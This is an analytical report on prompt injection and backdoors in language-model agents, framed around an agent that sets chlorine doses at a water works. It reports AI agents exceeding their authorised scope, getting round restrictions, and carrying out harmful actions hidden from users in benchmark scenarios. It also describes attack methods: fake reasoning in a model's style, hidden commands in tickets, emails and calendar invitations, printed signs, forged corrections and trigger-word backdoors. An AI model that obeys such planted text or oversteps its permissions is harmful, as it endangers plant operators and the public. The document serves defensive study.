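The newest measurements are encouraging. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Developers can evidently reduce the problem a great deal. How strong a result of 0% is depends on the number of trials, because even after 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could be 1%. Progress also may not last from one version to the next. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi described GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely intelligent but poor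 at understanding what its user wanted, with frequent "mission creep". This is an impression from use and from other users' reports, not a measurement.

Even a low failure rate adds up when a controller acts often. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found that under 0.01% of the model's outputs involved getting around a restriction. At exactly that rate, a controller that acted once a minute would do so about 53 times a year, and one that acted hourly would do so about once. The figure comes from office and coding work, so the rate in plant control could be much higher or lower. But a sentence in the prompt doesn't limit what the agent is able to do. Anthropic similarly said that its alignment training alone might not be enough and that models also need restricted access and continuous monitoring.

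### Cummings's case for a ban

Some engineers see failures like these as a reason to keep language models out of dangerous systems altogether. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Cummings argues that no generative AI should control, supervise or direct a weapon. Cummings applies the same argument to any system whose failure could directly or indirectly injure or kill someone, which would include a waterworks. The ban would last until developers can reliably predict hallucinations and have real-world facilities to test in.

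The argument rests on a ladder of four kinds of reasoning. Each level builds on the one below and involves more uncertainty. Cummings illustrates it mostly with drones and their use in war, and it transfers easily to water:

| Level | What it involves | Cummings's example | At the water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Automatic control of basic functions | Keeping a drone in balanced flight | Holding the residual at 0.5 mg/L |
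| Rule | Following stored procedures | Staying inside a set area and taking pictures | Closing the valve below 0.2 mg/L |
| Knowledge | Making a plan when no rule fits | Evading a jet that is dumping fuel on the drone | Deciding which of two conflicting analysers to trust |
| Expertise | Judgment when vital facts are unknown | Deciding whether a factory makes baby milk or biological weapons | Deciding whether to cut off the water during a fire, with lab results a day away |

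Ordinary automation and older forms of machine learning handle the first two levels well. Drones can't yet manage the upper two, so people supervise them remotely. Developers hope that a language model could take over at those levels, but Cummings argues that a model that hallucinates adds uncertainty where it is already greatest. Human supervision wouldn't solve this in combat, because operators who are under time pressure and receive a lot of false information tend to become overloaded and follow the machine without question.

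Much of the evidence for the models' weakness is now out of date. Cummings cites studies in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, made a successful plan in about 12% of attempts and found a route in 10.3%, and says that generative AI struggles with mathematics. Since then, AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which require planning, though it scored 70.3% with the benchmark's standard software. These results contradict the claim that language models can't plan or do mathematics.

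The ladder holds up better than the figures because its upper levels concern missing information rather than difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis was extremely hard to prove, but the proof didn't depend on unreliable sensor readings. Deciding what to do when two analysers conflict takes much less reasoning, but reasoning can't identify the failed analyser without sufficient evidence. The controller then has to recognise that it doesn't know, and the leading models of late 2026 differ most in this ability.

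Cummings overstates the case in saying that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, even with the same input. A network with fixed weights can be made to give exactly the same output for the same input, and many of the small networks in cameras and controllers routinely do. The mistake affects the paper's risk chart, which places systems by how dangerous their failure would be and how likely they are to repeat an answer. Switching off a language model's random sampling would move it towards the safe side of the chart without making it more accurate. Cummings acknowledges that the second scale could measure uncertainty instead, which would fix the problem.

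Without these two claims, the argument for a ban is narrower: nobody can tell in advance which of a model's answers will be false, and a system that can kill people shouldn't depend on such answers. Work like Kalai and colleagues' weakens the first part slightly by showing that models are more likely to get rare facts wrong than common ones. But it predicts error rates for whole classes of questions and can't identify which hour's chlorine target will be wrong. Cummings also cites a test in which a model that could look up source material still hallucinated in 68.6% of cases when turning data into text. Newer models would surely do better, but turning data into text is closer to reading a plant's instruments than answering quiz questions about law or history is.

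The paper's real-world evidence comes from self-driving cars, which rely on neural networks but generally not on language models. In US federal crash data, the car failed to detect an object in about 10% of crashes. In about twice as many, it detected something that wasn't there, braked hard and was struck from behind. Cummings regards these false detections as a kind of hallucination and points out that nobody can predict them well. The figures are shares of crashes, not crashes per kilometre, so they can't show whether the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

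The paper is weakest where it extends its argument from weapons to every safety-critical system. An operator may have seconds to stop a weapon and can't recall it afterwards, whereas the chlorine loop takes 15 minutes to respond and the water works can close a valve. Engineers also normally accept parts, such as pumps, that fail unpredictably, as long as failures are rare enough and something independent limits the damage. By that standard, a language model could choose chlorine targets even if nobody can yet predict its hallucinations, provided its errors are rare enough and the shut-off doesn't depend on it. The case against letting the model replace the shut-off still holds.

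Cummings concedes that a ban lasting until the technology matures could prevent it from maturing. Developers discovered how often self-driving cars brake for no reason only by putting them on real roads, and Cummings doubts that simulation alone could ever make generative AI ready for weapons. Cummings therefore proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and physical test ranges where developers could test systems in rare conditions without endangering the public. Such ranges would be very expensive for weapons and vehicles, but a water utility could build one for far less, with a tank, a pump and an analyser that are not connected to the public supply.

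## Why language models obey instructions hidden in data

Engineers choose the faults a model meets during testing, but once it is in service, anyone who can get text into its context window can choose part of its input and keep trying until something works. An attacker who uses prompt injection needs neither a password for the plant nor access to the model itself.

### One stream of tokens

Suppose the agent at the water works sets the chlorine target every hour. One of its tools fetches customers' emails, because complaints about smell can be an early sign of contamination. Each hour, the following happens:

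1. The harness collects the utility's standing instructions, the operator's latest request, the sensor readings and the emails.
2. It puts markers, called role tags, around each piece to show where it came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, list five standard roles: the system (standing instructions), the user, tool output, the model's own reasoning and its answers.
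3. The software converts everything, including the tags, into a single sequence of tokens.
4. The network generates its answer from that sequence, and the harness carries out any command in the answer.

Until the third step, the operator's request and a stranger's email are separate pieces of text. After that, only the tags show which is which. An attacker normally can't forge the tags, because the provider's software inserts them. But a tag is just more input to the network, and it affects the answer only as much as the network has learned to use it during training.

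Developers therefore train models to rank the roles. System instructions take priority over the user's, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions. This training makes the model less likely to obey an email, but nothing in these steps enforces the ranking. When a command to change the dose reaches the harness, the command doesn't show whether it originated with the operator or with the email. An ordinary operating system, by contrast, checks a program's permissions every time the program tries to open a protected file, and no wording inside a document can change the result.

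### Why databases were easier to fix

Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites store their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a utility's website lets customers find their bills by typing their names, and its carelessly written code pastes each name into an SQL command. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database may run it, which could let the visitor read or change every customer's record.

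Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the name belongs, and supplies the name separately. The database has already fixed what the command does, so it only compares the name with those on file and never runs it as a command, whatever the name contains.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security specialists in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect an equivalent fix for language models. David C explains that a model has no counterpart to the blank because "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give instructions priority, mark the data more clearly or try to detect attacks. All three methods add a distinction between instructions and data that isn't built into the technology, so David C thinks it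 very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

The article suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. For example, someone with no access to the chlorine pump could send an email that tricks the agent controlling it. David C advises designers to limit the possible damage with ordinary software, and says a language model may be a bad fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

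A further difference, which the article doesn't discuss, is that a database can do its job without interpreting the customer's name, but a model has to interpret an email to use it. If a customer writes that the water smells of manure, the model should take this into account when it sets the dose. If a utility prevented emails from having any influence, it would have no reason to connect them. It wants the model to treat them as evidence and never as orders, a distinction that is much harder to make in ordinary language than in SQL.

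### Style outweighs the tag

A model could obey a command hidden in a web page for two reasons. It might correctly identify the page as the source and follow the command anyway, or its internal state might not accurately represent the source. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found strong evidence for the second explanation in a paper at ICML, a machine learning conference.

As a network processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple statistical classifier that reads those numbers and estimates some property of the token, in this case its role. Real conversations would have been poor training material for the probes, because a real user's message has a user tag and also sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues instead took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in all five kinds of tag in turn. The words were identical, so the probes could learn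 only what the tags did to the network's internal numbers. For any token, a probe then gives a score such as

Userness = P(the role is "user" | the network's internal numbers for that token)

The probes had learned from tags alone, but they responded mostly to style when the researchers next applied them to text whose style and tags disagreed. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. The researchers also labelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models, these messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output.

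To test whether this confusion affects behaviour, the team had another model write fake reasoning in the style of the model under attack, then added it to harmful requests. Six OpenAI models from 2025 refused nearly all the requests without the fake reasoning, but complied with about 60% when it was added. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones. When the researchers reworded the fake reasoning to keep its argument but remove its style, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Rewording can change more than style, but a drop this large is hard to explain if the models were judging the argument.

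The team also tested the kind of attack that a plant's agent would face. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outsider. The command stayed the same, but the text around it varied across 212 templates, some of which claimed that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The templates varied claims about the source rather than style, so a plain statement can apparently confuse the network too. Both percentages depend on the researchers' templates, so they don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed.

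Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injection mainly by recognising attacks they met in training. They tested only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest models of late 2026 may be better at tracking where text comes from. If the conclusion holds for a plant's model, a good score against known attacks is little evidence that the model will resist new ones. This defence can also block legitimate requests, because a model that has learned to treat any request for less chlorine as an attack will treat the operator's requests the same way.

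### Routes into a plant

An attacker needs somewhere to write, and a plant offers many places. Some of them look like internal records.

Maintenance tickets are an obvious route for hidden instructions, because contractors and junior staff can often file them. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) put hostile text into tickets, alerts, logs and written procedures for agents that manage computer networks. Half the attacks were blatant, and the other half imitated normal business, for example by claiming that a manager had already approved a change. With no defences, three small models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attempts. Larger models would probably do better, but the attackers in this test had very little access. They could write in a ticket but couldn't alter the real approval records, which the unprotected agents never checked.

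A log may record text that an outsider supplied, such as the name typed in a failed login, even though logs and alarm descriptions seem safer because machines generate them. However, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of attacks through security logs, reports that the models companies now use in production largely resist the most direct kinds of injection.

Manuals and data sheets come from suppliers, so an attacker could tamper with them before they reach the plant. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested such attacks with synthetic documents, including safety data sheets and maintenance notes. The attacks succeeded in 57.0% of trials when the planted text was inside the document and in 73.2% when it was at the end of the prompt. Success rates differed greatly between the five models, three of which were small.

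*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a real control room. Five agents, each with its own job, ran a simulated nuclear plant. Attackers could send notices from outside, impersonate staff, forge vendor advisories or speak through a compromised helper agent. They had up to ten messages per session. Depending on the model, 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions ended with the loss of a critical safety function, one of six conditions the plant must maintain to stay safe. The plant was a simplified text simulation, and a fixed program stood in for the humans who approve major actions, so the rates don't carry over to a real reactor.

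The same experiment offers some evidence that models from different companies could usefully check each other. Of 149 attack sessions, about a third defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four, which suggests that the models have different weaknesses. However, Lee and colleagues replayed the same recorded messages to every model. An attacker who knew that two models had to agree could look for messages that worked on both.

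Text can also reach a model through a camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used printed signs to misdirect models that control drones and vehicles. In one driving test, a sign had no effect until the researchers changed its colours, without changing the words. They therefore wrote a program that searches for the most effective combination of wording, colour, size and position. Its best success rates were 95.5% for a drone tracking an object and 81.8% for a driving system, both in simulation, and at least 87% for a real robotic vehicle. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) also considers notices on counters and labels on appliances, but it fed the text straight to the models, so it did not test whether they could read it through a camera. At the water works, an agent that reads a pressure gauge from a photograph would also read a sticker next to the gauge.

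### From a calendar to a boiler

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that injected text could operate equipment in a home. They attacked Google's assistant Gemini, which could read a user's calendar and control devices such as lights, windows and a boiler.

Google had divided the work among several agents. One handled the calendar and another the home, and only a central model could start either of them. Each agent had its own context and passed only its output to the central model. This should have stopped text in the calendar from affecting the boiler.

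The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with hostile text in its title. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the calendar agent returned their titles, and the hostile text entered the central model's context window. The text described an action to take after the victim's next ordinary remark. When the victim thanked the assistant, the central model called the home agent, which switched on the boiler. The same method opened windows and turned on lights.

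Nassi and colleagues tested only their own accounts and reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google then added several defences, including asking users to confirm sensitive actions. The researchers judged that such measures could reduce the risks from mostly high or critical to between very low and medium.

The separation between agents failed because the central model had to read the calendar agent's output to answer the question. A utility could make the same mistake by having one agent read the emails and another set the chlorine target, since an email can still affect the dose through any summary that passes between them. The delay would also make an investigation harder, because the log would show the dose change right after a harmless remark from the operator.

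### Tampering with the model itself

Prompt injection works on a model that no one has tampered with. An attacker who can interfere with training can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen word triggers.

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built such a backdoor into a robot's planner in *MuTRAP*, presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. The planner combined a general language model on a central server with a small set of extra parameters trained for the robot's tasks. The researchers poisoned the training data for the extra parameters and left the general model untouched. Across seven models, the planner produced the full harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of tests that included a trigger word, and behaved normally in at least 99.4% of tests without one. In a demonstration, a robot that was supposed to serve an apple picked up a toy knife and moved to cut a toy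 hand.

A utility could easily miss a backdoor in testing. If the trigger is a nonsense word that no tester would type, 3,000 tests without a failure would not show whether the backdoor exists. Better separation of instructions from data wouldn't help either, because the trigger can be part of the user's own request. The utility has to control the source of its model and of anything added to it. The team also designed a second system, based on a language model, that reviews each step of a robot's plan. One of the researchers told Popular Science that it was "reasonably accurate" at catching harmful plans, which is well short of what a safety function needs.

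### Can anyone fix the flaw?

Two papers offer mathematical arguments that certain defences must fail. Both are mainly about guardrails and filters meant to stop people from getting harmful material out of a model, rather than emails with hidden instructions to change a chlorine target.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

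1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n, and for a forbidden prompt x consider the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits". This is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first x for which the checker accepts the statement.
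4. That program is short. The only part that depends on n is the number itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is a million, that is 20 bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program much shorter than n bits would have printed x, so the statement about x would be false. The checker can therefore never verify the statement for any x, although it is often true.

Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concludes that whatever guardrails an AI system has, some prompts will make it disregard its rules. NIST announced the result in June 2026.

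The proof doesn't establish this. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a harmful prompt without any information about program length. There are also finite sets of rules that no wording can defeat, such as a filter that blocks every message or a form that accepts only yes or no, though neither is useful for reading emails. Vassilev's practical advice to keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails and plan for quick recovery is still sound, but the long record of broken filters supports it better than the theorem does.

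*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter with much less computing time than the model it protects can't distinguish some harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. An attacker hides a forbidden request inside such a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to solve it and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, because a filter is worth having only if it takes much less computing to run than the model.

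The result depends on a standard assumption in cryptography, and it shows only that some model exists for which filtering fails. Ball and colleagues built that model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network.

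They also prove that filters on a model's output can fail, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Where harm is obvious, they note, a filter is trivial to build. At a water plant, an ordinary program can immediately detect that a chlorine target of 5 mg/L is above the limit of 4.0, but it can't as easily detect that a target of 0.5 is too low after a day of heavy rain.

Neither paper rules out a model that keeps instructions and data apart internally. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model and leave open what its architecture and weights could achieve. Vassilev claims that the theorems cover every architecture, but the argument has the same gap for each one. Ye and colleagues cite several attempts to build a label for each token's source into the network's internal representation, so that the label doesn't depend only on tags at the edges of a passage.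 They treat clean separation as an open research question. A successful design would have to ensure that no wording in an email could change the email's label, and that the rest of the network treated the email according to that label. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, so the claim that prompt injection can't be fixed fairly describes current models but is unproven for future ones.

Even perfect separation would leave a plant exposed to false information. The most successful attacks in Watson, Bücheler and Richards's study used text claiming that a figure in a document was wrong and giving another. These attacks worked in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, and in 45% of trials against the most resistant model. Watson and colleagues suggest that such text passes for an ordinary correction. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on power-grid agents, examines a related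 weakness. An agent and the program that checks it can agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same corrupted evidence. The paper found no earlier work in its field that had tested this.

At the water works, a forged maintenance note might state that the chlorine analyser reads 0.2 mg/L too low. The note contains no instruction, so a model that obeyed only the operator could still believe it and cut the dose. A conscientious human might do the same. Measuring the chlorine with a second instrument would expose the forgery, unless the attacker could alter that reading too.

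## Are more capable models harder to hijack?

No current model reliably separates instructions from data, so a utility whose agent reads emails depends partly on how well the model resists hostile emails. Models became far better at mathematics, coding and planning between 2024 and 2026, which could plausibly have made them either more or less resistant.

The recognition hypothesis is that more capable models are harder to hijack because they are better at detecting attacks. A model that understands disinfection should recognize, as a good operator would, that an order to halve the dose is out of place in a complaint about the taste of the water. The obedience hypothesis is that more capable models are easier to hijack because they follow instructions better, whoever wrote them. An early model might miss a command in the fourth paragraph of an email, or fail to work out which tool changes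 the dose. A newer model can find the command, understand it and carry it out.

Both effects could operate at once, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. A weak model can also look robust because it fails to carry out the attacker's task. This kind of safety doesn't help a utility, because the model would fail at the operator's tasks too.

Some early evidence favoured the obedience hypothesis. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest begun in 2022, collected tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry asked models to repeat a sentence without obeying an instruction inside it, and larger models were more likely to obey. In 2025, researchers led by Nikolaus Howe reported at the ICML conference that size alone did not reliably make a model more robust. But when they trained models on examples of attacks, a method called adversarial training, the larger models needed fewer examples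 to learn to resist. If that holds generally, more capable models are easier to train to resist attacks, but they still need that training.

### Two large tests with weak correlations

The security firm Gray Swan tested AI agents against human attackers in a large public competition, with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes as partners. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page.

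In most scenarios, the agent had to do something harmful and hide it from the user. For example, an assistant checking for urgent emails had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The equivalent at the water works would be an agent that cuts the dose and then reports an uneventful night.

The participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 main scenarios and against Opus in 13.

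Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean that attack success fell in a straight line as capability rose and 0 would mean no linear relation. Squaring −0.31 gives about 0.1, so capability accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in attack success between models. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that if capability made no difference, about three samples in ten would show a correlation at least this strong by chance. With only 13 models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The data are compatible with anything from a large benefit of capability to a small penalty.

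Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, yet attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for the mid-sized Sonnet and 1.3% for the small Haiku. Comparing models within a family comes closer to isolating the effect of capability, because one company probably trains its models in similar ways. But the Claude models differed in more than capability, since the organisers let Haiku reason before answering and turned reasoning off for the other two. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

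A later benchmark, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found a similar correlation using a different method. It gave agents 40 long computing tasks, such as repairing or installing software, and planted hostile text in files, file names and program output. The 56 prepared attacks had goals such as stealing an access key or switching off a safeguard. The 19 models ranged from a Llama with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model judged the attacks successful in 3.2% to 41.9% of runs, depending on the model tested, with an average of 19.6%. Fixed checks gave an average of 15.4%.

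The correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, was −0.28. For 19 models, the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 0.46, so this result could also be chance. Two weak correlations in the same direction are slightly better evidence than one, but some models appear in both studies, so the results aren't independent.

Nguyen and colleagues found a stronger link, of about 0.50, between attack success and the number of steps a model takes when nobody is attacking it. The link disappeared when they compared longer and shorter tasks done by the same model. Models that take many steps may therefore be easier to hijack for some reason other than reading more hostile text along the way, and giving such a model shorter tasks might not help.

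### What happens after 15 attempts

Newer models are much harder to hijack. In July 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on how the company tested the model. It included results on a benchmark from a further round of Gray Swan's competition, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, each of which had worked on several models. The benchmark estimates how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

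If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 5, p is 0.002, and 1 − 0.998¹⁵ is about 3%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, p is 0.031, and 1 − 0.969¹⁵ is about 38%. The observed figures are lower:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | 15 independent attempts would give |
|---|---|---|---|
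| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Rounding explains part of the gap for Opus 5, since a true rate of 0.15% would appear as 0.2% and give 2.2% after 15 attempts. The main reason is probably that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 22% of the test cases gave way 14% of the time and the other 78% never did. A single attempt would succeed 0.22 × 0.14, or 3.1%, of the time. Within 15 attempts, the attacker would succeed in

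0.22 × (1 − 0.86¹⁵) ≈ 19.7%

of cases, which is very close to Sol's result. The first few attempts break most of the weak cases, and later ones are mostly wasted on cases that never give way.

An older model shows the same flattening over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

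This offers a utility little reassurance, because the utility doesn't know whether its own agent is one of the weak cases. In the example, a utility whose agent was a weak case would face a 14% risk from each hostile email rather than 3.1%. An attack that works once may also keep working. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, each against the model it had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. An attacker who needed 500 emails to find one that worked could reuse that email rather than start the search again.

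An attack success rate of 0.2% is also not comparable to the same failure rate in a safety function, because the attacker decides how many hostile emails the model receives. A shut-off that fails once in 500 demands is within SIL 2, but it may face only one demand a year, and faults and weather determine when. At one hostile email an hour, with independent attempts, an attacker would have an even chance of success within about two weeks. Flattening would lengthen that time in some plants and shorten it in others.

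### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was the most robust model it evaluated on this benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may have included safeguards, so this difference would, if anything, favour the rivals.

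The benchmark could also favour Anthropic and any developer that trains heavily against known attacks. Anthropic and other developers helped Gray Swan build it. After the earlier competition, the organisers gave each participating company the attacks that had targeted its models, and the company could train on them. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

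Schneier (2026) concluded in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The July figures support the claim about specific cases, but the theorems on filters and guardrails don't prove the general claim for future models.

Which version of GPT-5.6 looks hardest to hijack depends on the attacks used. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, which fits the recognition hypothesis well. The order was reversed in OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, where 3.77% of attempts succeeded against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains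 and Agent Risks*. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence that Luna is safer. But a utility that read only OpenAI's figures would have no reason to avoid Luna, even though attacks written by outsiders succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sol.

OpenAI's next model improved a little on the company's own measure. In October, Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. It scored 97.13% against instructions hidden in outside content, which implies a failure rate of 2.87%. If OpenAI used the same tests for this model and the previous one, the failure rate for hidden instructions fell by about a quarter in two months.

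### The ranking changes with the task

In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic also published tests against attackers who adjust their methods to the model. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. In 14 more, the model operated a computer through its screen. For browsing, professional attackers prepared 129 web environments, each with ten attempts. The figures below are for models that reason before acting and have no added safeguards:

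| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding, share of attempts | Computer use, share of attempts | Browsing, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 ranks last of the four on the Gray Swan benchmark but first in coding and browsing. Anthropic describes recent Opus and Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5, yet browser attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 32 times as often as those on Sonnet 5.

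Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but scored 2.8% and 2.6% on the Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But noise of that size can't explain a 32-fold difference.

A low success rate per attempt can also hide how widespread a weakness is. In coding, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. An engineer choosing a model for one plant should consider both numbers, because the plant is a single scenario and an attacker may be able to try it many times.

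How an agent receives information also affects how easily it is hijacked. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. But the competition results don't support a general rule that a utility's agent should use tools that return text instead of operating the control screen with a mouse. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that used tools, 3.1% on those that operated a screen and 2.5% on those that wrote code. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was higher for screens (16.2%) than for tools (8.9%).

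Newer or larger models have sometimes been easier to hijack. In *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne reports that attackers in an April 2026 Anthropic test succeeded against the larger Opus 4.6 in 80% of browser scenarios and against Sonnet 4.6 in 55%. In *Claude Opus 4.8 Is Not Safer Than 4.7. Its Harness Is*, cozypet points out that Opus 4.8 without safeguards was less robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In an earlier Anthropic browser test, 13.8% of attempts succeeded against both Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did slightly better, at 12.0%, although it had done worse than Sonnet 4.5 in the public competition.

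When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic reported the best score so far on a Gray Swan benchmark, but on coding and computer-use safety tests the model scored worse than one earlier model and better than another. A utility that upgrades to a more capable model could therefore make its agent easier to hijack, and it would have to repeat its own attack tests on every version to find out.

### Training against attacks

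OpenAI separated the effect of training from that of capability by training GPT-5 Mini, a small model, to rank instructions correctly when they conflict. OpenAI reported that the model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between standing instructions and a user's instructions, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between an application's developer and its user. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, stayed at 0.83, so greater scientific ability can't explain the improvement.

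The model didn't improve by refusing everything, either. On one test of whether it avoids needless refusals, its score rose from 0.79 to a perfect 1.00, and on another it fell from 0.91 to 0.90. A measure of how much people like the answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The conflicting instructions came from developers and users, who are both entitled to give some instructions, rather than from strangers who hide commands in emails. OpenAI says the training also improved resistance to prompt injection.

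The experiment weakens the obedience hypothesis, which treats following instructions as a single skill. Following instructions from any text is a different skill from following the right person's instructions. Developers can train a model to do the second, and a more capable model may learn it from fewer examples, as Howe's team found.

Training also explains why a model can improve greatly on one test and hardly at all on another. OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, and used its prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. One class of attack, which uses fake reasoning to exploit role confusion, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

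On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol and 20.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.5. Training on GPT-Red's attacks evidently did little against those written by Gray Swan's human competitors. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models resist injection mainly by recognising attacks they met in training. A developer's report of near-perfect resistance to its own attacker is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attack in a stranger's email.

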